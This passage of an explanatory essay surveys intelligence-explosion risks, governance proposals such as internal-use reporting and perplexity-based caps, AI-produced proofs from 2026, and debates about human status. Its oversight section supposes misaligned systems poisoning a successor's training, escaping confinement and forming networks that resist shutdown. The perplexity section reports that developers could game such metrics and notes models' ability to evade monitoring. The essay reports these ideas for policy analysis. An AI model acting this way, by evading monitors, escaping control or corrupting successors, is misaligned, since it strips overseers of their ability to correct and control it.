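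Cyberattacks are a more balanced case because AI can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses, and can also write the fixes. But a hospital may need to test a fix and find a time to switch off its machines before installing it, and attackers can exploit the weakness in the meantime.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous if it appears before its developer has good safeguards against misuse. At today's pace, there might be a few years between noticing such a danger and facing it. Governments could use that time to strengthen their defences or agree not to develop the most dangerous abilities. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period, but the work would take just as long.

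### Losing the ability to oversee AI

People now catch many mistakes in AI research because they do part of the research themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over, people could lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. If 100 reviewers can each check 20 changes a day, they can check all the work of a company that makes 2,000 changes a day. If the company's AI systems start making 200,000 a day, the same reviewers can check only 1 per cent. After a few years of nobody doing the work by hand, they may also be worse at judging the changes they do check.

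A company could have other AI systems do the checking, but researchers do not yet know how to make this reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee. If a system had aims that its developers did not intend, it might "poison" the training of its successor so that the successor shared them. People would then be looking for the fault in the successor, which they would understand less well than the earlier system.

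A system might also escape the computers its operators meant to confine it to. Chan and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their intended scope. These incidents make escape a practical concern, but they don't show that agents would keep working against people for long. More capable agents might form networks that nobody could easily shut down. At worst, people could lose all influence over the future or die out.

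The speed of the explosion matters more for this danger than for any other. When progress is slow, people can study each generation of AI before relying on it to build the next. If several generations arrive within a few months, a company has to choose between examining them properly and keeping up with its rivals.

### A small lead that becomes decisive

Courts, elections, rival companies and rival armies limit what anyone can do, but only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. An intelligence explosion could change that. A state slightly ahead in military research might turn its lead into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. Rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack it before it got that far. Chan and colleagues therefore count the prospect of an explosion as a cause of conflict, even if the explosion never happens.

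The same could happen within a country. A small group with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, automation could remove one of the oldest checks on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. If a president orders something illegal, officials, police officers and soldiers can stop it if enough of them refuse to carry it out, but AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse.

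The usual remedy for concentrated power is to let technology spread. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best openly available models were about four months behind the best private ones. A four-month lead is modest today but would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. Open models also give powerful tools to people who would misuse them, so spreading the technology to reduce the danger from concentrated power can increase the danger from fast-moving threats.

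### Why the effects could be milder

All three dangers depend on assumptions that could prove wrong. AI may become superhuman in mathematics and programming long before it does in other fields, which would give society longer to respond. This is a good argument about most jobs but not about cyberattacks, because programming is the skill attackers need.

A better reason to doubt sudden change is that physical work is slow. A hostile AI or an ambitious government would need materials, machines and tests to build a new weapon, just as a company does to develop a new medicine. But the slow pace of physical work offers little protection against dangers that arise entirely on computers, such as the loss of oversight inside an AI company.

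Safety research could speed up too. AI systems could test other systems and look for hidden faults. They could also help people with different views reach agreement, as a 2024 experiment suggests. Chan and colleagues also note that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, so advancing them could make the world more stable. Whether safety research keeps pace depends on how easily people can check it. A computer can measure whether a training program runs faster, but no simple test shows that a very capable system will stay honest when nobody is watching.

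These considerations make the worst outcomes less likely, but they don't make an explosion safe. The delays that limit sudden harm also limit the benefits at least as much.

### Institutions and the speed of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of the transformation to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that people should not think of AI as something like a separate species. They did not mean that it was unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

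The "quadrant" in the title comes from a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. People in one corner think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many chief executives of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

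Their example is medicine. An enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether trials could be faster. If regulators and researchers safely halved the eight years of testing in the earlier example, a drug that AI discovered instantly would reach patients in four years instead of eight, and the reform would save as much time as the AI did.

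This account is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most businesses. It is less reassuring about the dangers Chan and colleagues describe, because criminals don't need an institution to approve their tools. Some institutions also change quickly. AI companies have reorganised their own research around agents within about a year, and an intelligence explosion depends on that change.

Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they doubt that current tests measure it well, because most use tasks that are easy to check. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which is sensible because such results have gone out of date quickly.

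They also want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Since they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on keeping those models from people who would misuse them. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a secret model, an open one or none.

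### Reporting on automated research

Chan and colleagues argue that governments' first priority should be to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Developers use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, so research could become largely automated without the public knowing. Existing reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't say which figures companies must provide.

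Chan and colleagues suggest three kinds of report:

- How companies divide their research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. These figures would give better estimates of the returns to research effort, r.
- How much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, which could reveal the start of an explosion.
- How people supervise AI researchers, how a company decides to give them more work, and what has gone wrong.

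Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside the largest companies. The United States already stations government inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Detailed reports could help competitors if they leaked. But reporting is useful whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, and it would slow research very little. Kapoor and colleagues should also be able to agree with Chan and colleagues on reporting more easily than on any other response. But knowing about an explosion does not stop it, so governments would need to decide beforehand what they would do with the information.

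### Limits on the pace of progress

Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research. A law could let a company continue only if it properly monitored the AI systems doing its research, or could cap how much AI abilities may rise in a given period. Officials could prepare to pause particular work in a data centre, and could require companies to run risky systems on computers with no outside connection.

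A country that slowed down alone might fall behind, so Chan and colleagues recommend research on how to verify international agreements. In the meantime, governments could share information about incidents, rehearse a crisis in war games, and say how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded its automated research. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse the power to slow development, for example by using a badly designed rule to hold back every company except a favoured one.

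In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits among themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They warn that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

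They propose that companies limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards. They would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But without these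 details, a company could accept both principles without changing what it does.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It comes directly from the error that training reduces:

perplexity = e^(average error per token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have an average error of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability were 0.5, perplexity would fall to 2, so lower perplexity is better.

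Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, explains the choice in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He points out that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. An ideal code needs two bits for a token with a probability of 0.25 but only one for a token with a probability of 0.5, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress enormous amounts of data, and that the later stages of training mainly harness it.

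He published OpenAI's own perplexity figures and suggested that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Perplexity is a useful measure because it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became too easy, and because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as extra chips. A limit on compute alone would miss the better methods, as a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

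Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool. But the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table combines scores from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, with the comparison from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

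| OpenAI model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. 凤凰网科技 reports his view that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the figure got worse while the model stayed just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could do excellent research and still score badly at predicting ordinary text.

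Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce systems that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem, as well as the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak connection between perplexity and specific dangers, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. Because he also mentioned "other measurements", Kaplan's argument counts mainly against using perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing progress.

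In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much good a cap would do. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of their progress. At Anthropic, that would roughly cancel the acceleration that METR estimated. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, and it might well not, because companies facing a cap would work much harder on everything the cap didn't cover.

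Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion but also the hardest to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. Perplexity can be measured much more precisely but is less relevant, so a workable agreement would probably need both measures, and outsiders to check the figures.

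### Preparing to adapt

Some preparations would help even if every attempt to slow AI failed. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI, as well as better medical defences against biological attack. Governments could direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases by granting computing power, offering prizes or promising to buy a future product. Much of this has to start early, because new laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to establish.

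Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI to respond faster. This conflicts with their warning about power, since a government that relies on AI needs fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order. They suggest requiring government systems to obey the law, telling the public how those systems are meant to behave, and giving citizens and civil society AI tools good enough to detect and challenge abuses. Legislatures and courts would need such tools as well. Otherwise, it would mostly be the executive that became faster.

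## How the idea changes people's picture of the world

An intelligence explosion might produce discoveries that people couldn't predict or understand. The expectation alone is already having effects. People who take the idea seriously may think differently about the future, their work and what makes humans special, even if no explosion ever comes.

### Predicting what greater minds would do

The best-known claim about the future is that nobody can predict what will happen after superintelligence arrives. Vinge based it on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines that could do this much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and that people would then have to discard their models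 of the world.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to notice that the future was becoming harder to imagine. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology could do had once been able to place whatever they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close to the present. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

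How well people can predict the world after an intelligence explosion depends on the kind of mind it produces. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. A merely faster human mind should be easier to anticipate, because it would have the same sorts of ideas as people, only sooner. An explosion that compressed five years of ordinary progress into six months might therefore still be predictable in principle, but leave people too little time to make forecasts.

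Even a strongly superhuman mind would be predictable in some respects. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but the beginner can be almost certain of losing. Physics also sets limits that apply to any mind. London and Sydney are about 12,400 kilometres apart in a straight line through the Earth, so even a superhuman mind couldn't send a message between them in less than 0.041 seconds. Incentives are a weaker guide. Two rival systems that run on electricity will probably both try to secure a supply, whatever else they want, but this assumes that they have lasting aims and that neither has already beaten the other.

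Vinge relied on such constraints himself. He predicted that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman machines, and that nobody could safely confine such a machine. His claim is convincing as a limit on how much detail people can predict. They can forecast some outcomes and rule out others, but they can't say what a mind much better than their own would invent, and those inventions may be what they most need to know about.

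### Answers without reasons

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worried more about understanding AI's results than about predicting AI. A talk about a program that played Go led him to write *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *16 May 2018* (2018), he asked whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand.

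Enlightenment thinkers wanted people to test claims by their own reason. Kissinger thought AI threatened this habit because it finds patterns in data without explaining the reality behind them. According to *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (Hui, 2019), Kissinger's message seems to be that AI is superseding the Enlightenment philosophy it came from. Kissinger wanted people to look for a new philosophy to guide AI.

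Kissinger developed the argument in *The Age of AI* (2021), with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and in *Genesis* (2024), with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. The earlier book uses the antibiotic halicin as an example. Researchers trained a model on about 2,000 molecules, labelled by whether they stopped bacteria from growing, and used it to search 61,000 others. The model picked out halicin, which worked, although chemists could not say which features of the molecule had led the model to it.

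Not knowing how someone found an answer is different from not knowing why it is right. People have always accepted answers without knowing how they were found. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often could not explain where his formulas came from, and other mathematicians proved many of them later. Kissinger's thesis is much more troubling if people also have to accept answers without reasons they can understand.

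### Three proofs from 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the thesis, because a proof consists of reasons. Three results from the autumn of 2026 differ greatly in how easily people can follow them.

The most accessible result is Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat region through the origin that the rule maps into itself. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (2x + y, 3y) sends each point (x, 0) to (2x, 0), so the horizontal axis is invariant. If the coordinates are complex numbers, every operator on a space with finitely many dimensions has an invariant line.

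In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no invariant line. The space ℓ² contains every infinite list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Shifting each list one place to the right and putting a zero in front leaves no line invariant, but it maps the set of lists that begin with zero into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A bounded operator stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its elements.

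In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes, but they withdrew their paper after a gap came to light within days, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves the answer is no. Claude built an operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, as the limit of operators that extend simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Claude had read a construction from OpenAI's October work on an easier version of the problem, and found a different way to connect the pieces.

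People could follow this argument, so Kissinger's thesis does not fit this case. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is harder to classify. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Circular ripples closing in on one point of a pond make a tall peak when they meet, but only for an instant. The conjecture is roughly that waves in general behave like this, so at a typical moment they are far less focused than the worst case allows. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation as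 the key step, as 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The proof also settles the famous Kakeya and Stein conjectures, which follow from local smoothing.

Mathematicians can study and reuse a new equation, but they need time to do so. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results meant.

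The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, comes closest to what Kissinger feared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge had not yet written a paper explaining it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years. A computer can check every line, but no person could keep the whole argument in mind. People do not understand the proof yet, but they may if someone finds a shorter version.

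### Certain but poorly understood

All three proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. This check removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to read the statement in Lean to confirm that it is the theorem people meant to prove.

Claude's theorem would be false without the word "closed". Applying an operator T repeatedly to any non-zero point x of ℓ² gives x, Tx, T²x and so on. The finite linear combinations of these points form a subspace that T maps into itself and that never fills ℓ². So every operator has an invariant subspace if the subspace need not be closed. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the Lean statement requires the subspace to be closed and describes the right kind of space. It also rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three different checkers. The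 proof failed when the condition was deleted, as it should.

On 6 October OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

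A correct proof of the right statement can still leave a reader without an understanding of why it is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Algebra proves this, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². You can also arrange n² dots in a square and see that the next odd number of dots fits exactly along two adjacent sides to make the next square. Both arguments are certain, but many people feel that they understand why the result is true only from the picture.

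In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made this difference the centre of a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems may rise without any increase in human understanding. Students may also lose the problems they used to learn from.

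Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians value understanding because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems because they lead to understanding. He puts himself in the first group, whose temperament might seem wrong by the declaration's standard.

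Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have rewarded papers and citations for decades. He also questions the assumption that AI will become superb at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

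Doğan's last point matters most for an intelligence explosion. A system that can find a proof might also be able to teach it, and Claude's five pages were clear enough for people to check. But readers need time to follow an explanation, and better AI doesn't give them more of it. If discoveries came ten times faster, mathematicians would have to choose which tenth to study, however clear the papers were. So the medallists are right that understanding could fall behind, though the cause may be the number of results more than their strangeness.

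Some institutions have already begun to test whether authors understand their results, separately from whether the results are correct. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they have to be able to explain what they submit. An author could still rehearse an explanation, and the rule can't ensure that anyone else understands the paper.

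### The human place

This dispute could affect mathematicians' self-regard as well as their knowledge. In 1917 Sigmund Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love, the last of which was his own work on psychoanalysis. The philosopher Luciano Floridi added a fourth in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014).

| Associated with | What people had to give up |
|---|---|
| Copernicus | A home at the centre of the universe |
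| Darwin | A separate origin from other animals |
| Freud | Full knowledge and control of their own minds |
| Turing | A unique position in reasoning and handling information |

An intelligence explosion would make the fourth blow to people's self-image much more severe. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would surpass people at almost everything, while a calculator surpasses them only at arithmetic.

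Lists like this oversimplify history. Many medieval thinkers regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest place, so moving the Earth away from it was not obviously a demotion. Such changes also upset some people more than others. In 1950 Turing suggested that intellectuals would be especially reluctant to believe in thinking machines, because they value thought more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

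In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) writes that he finds it unpleasant to imagine a future where people get the right answer from AI without carrying economic ideas in their heads, because so much of his own status rests on a particular way of thinking. He still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits. Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans do it. He writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared because language models succeeded without insights into how humans prove theorems, but he still finds that question worth studying.

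The usual reply is that human worth never depended on being the cleverest. Parents don't love a child less for being slow at mathematics, and courts don't give more rights to people with higher IQs. Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles. A person either has this capacity or lacks it, and doesn't lose it because someone else reasons better. If an AI had the same capacity, it would have the same moral standing as people, but this would not reduce theirs.

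This reply answers the fear of losing worth, but people also fear losing status, income and political influence, which often do depend on being better than others at something or on being needed. People still play chess long after computers became unbeatable, because they enjoy it and compete with one another. But a professional translator whose clients switch to AI may enjoy translating as much as ever and still have to find another job. Telling such people that their lives have the same value as before is reasonable, but it doesn't address what they have lost.

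Vinge thought the deepest shock would come from the new minds contradicting people's basic idea of a self, rather than from humanity losing its central place. These minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. That would make it unclear how to count persons, whereas earlier blows changed people's opinion of their rank. The shock would be greatest if humans became such minds themselves, since someone whose mind kept growing for thousands of years might eventually have little in common with the person they were at the start.

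### The charge of religion

Language about minds beyond human understanding often sounds religious. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ended his argument with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as what mind becomes when it outgrows our comprehension. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the hopes of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with those in ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers were dissatisfied with the present world, expected a radically better one soon, and promised that people would live in it with new and superior bodies.

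Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned the comparison into a criticism in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thought that people who expected a superhuman AI to take over were relying on five assumptions:

- AI is already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- It will become a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
- People can recreate human intelligence in silicon.
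- Intelligence can grow without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of the five, and concluded that the belief resembled a religious one.

The comparison with religion adds nothing to this argument. People should accept or reject the belief based on how well its assumptions are supported, whether or not it resembles a religion. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his idea because it looked too much like the creation story. The 1965 discovery of faint radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most of them.

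Kelly's assumptions also need to be judged separately. There is still no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, but a limited intelligence explosion does not require that. His doubts about general ability are less convincing now that one family of language models writes software, settles open problems in mathematics and answers medical questions.

Still, the form of a belief can be a reason for caution. People who long for immortality, or who see themselves as living at the most important moment in history, may accept weak arguments, so their confidence should count for less than their evidence. Kelly's comparison would fit a believer who keeps postponing the great event without becoming less sure of it. Vinge did better by giving dates and saying that, if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving because designers could not automate the complex work of designing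 it. Wishful thinking can also support the opposite view, since it is comforting to believe that nothing so disruptive could happen.

### Expectations in 2026

Vinge predicted that the Singularity would "loom vaster and vaster" over human affairs until the notion became commonplace. This has begun to happen, at least in politics. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. That same month, an essay on AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

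Public statements like these show that leaders consider the idea respectable and perhaps useful. A prime minister who wants an international agreement has a reason to stress the danger, and a party journal publishes what suits the party. Neither statement is evidence of how many British or Chinese citizens have heard of an intelligence explosion, let alone whether the idea has changed how they see their lives.

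Surveys come closer to showing what ordinary people think. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of the gap seems to come from how fast they expect it to improve. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, so working there may not have changed their minds. The same problem affects OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, which surveyed scientists who use ChatGPT and found that 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

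Specialist forecasters gave much later dates for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These forecasts and those of Anthropic's staff could both be right, since an AI could make one great discovery decades before it surpassed good lawyers, accountants and teachers. The institute also collected its forecasts in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results.

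None of these surveys asked directly about an intelligence explosion, and someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from steady progress alone. These surveys also can't show that anyone's outlook has changed, because there are no earlier answers to the same questions to compare them with. In the 2017 survey, half of the researchers thought the intelligence explosion argument was unlikely to be right. Asking a similar group the same question again, with the same wording, would help show whether views have changed.

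People's forecasts about AI may have little connection with how they live, so researchers could also ask whether people have changed their savings, careers or plans for children because of what they expect from AI. A student who thinks AI will surpass every mathematician within five years but starts a doctorate in mathematics anyway may not really believe the forecast, or may simply want to understand mathematics.
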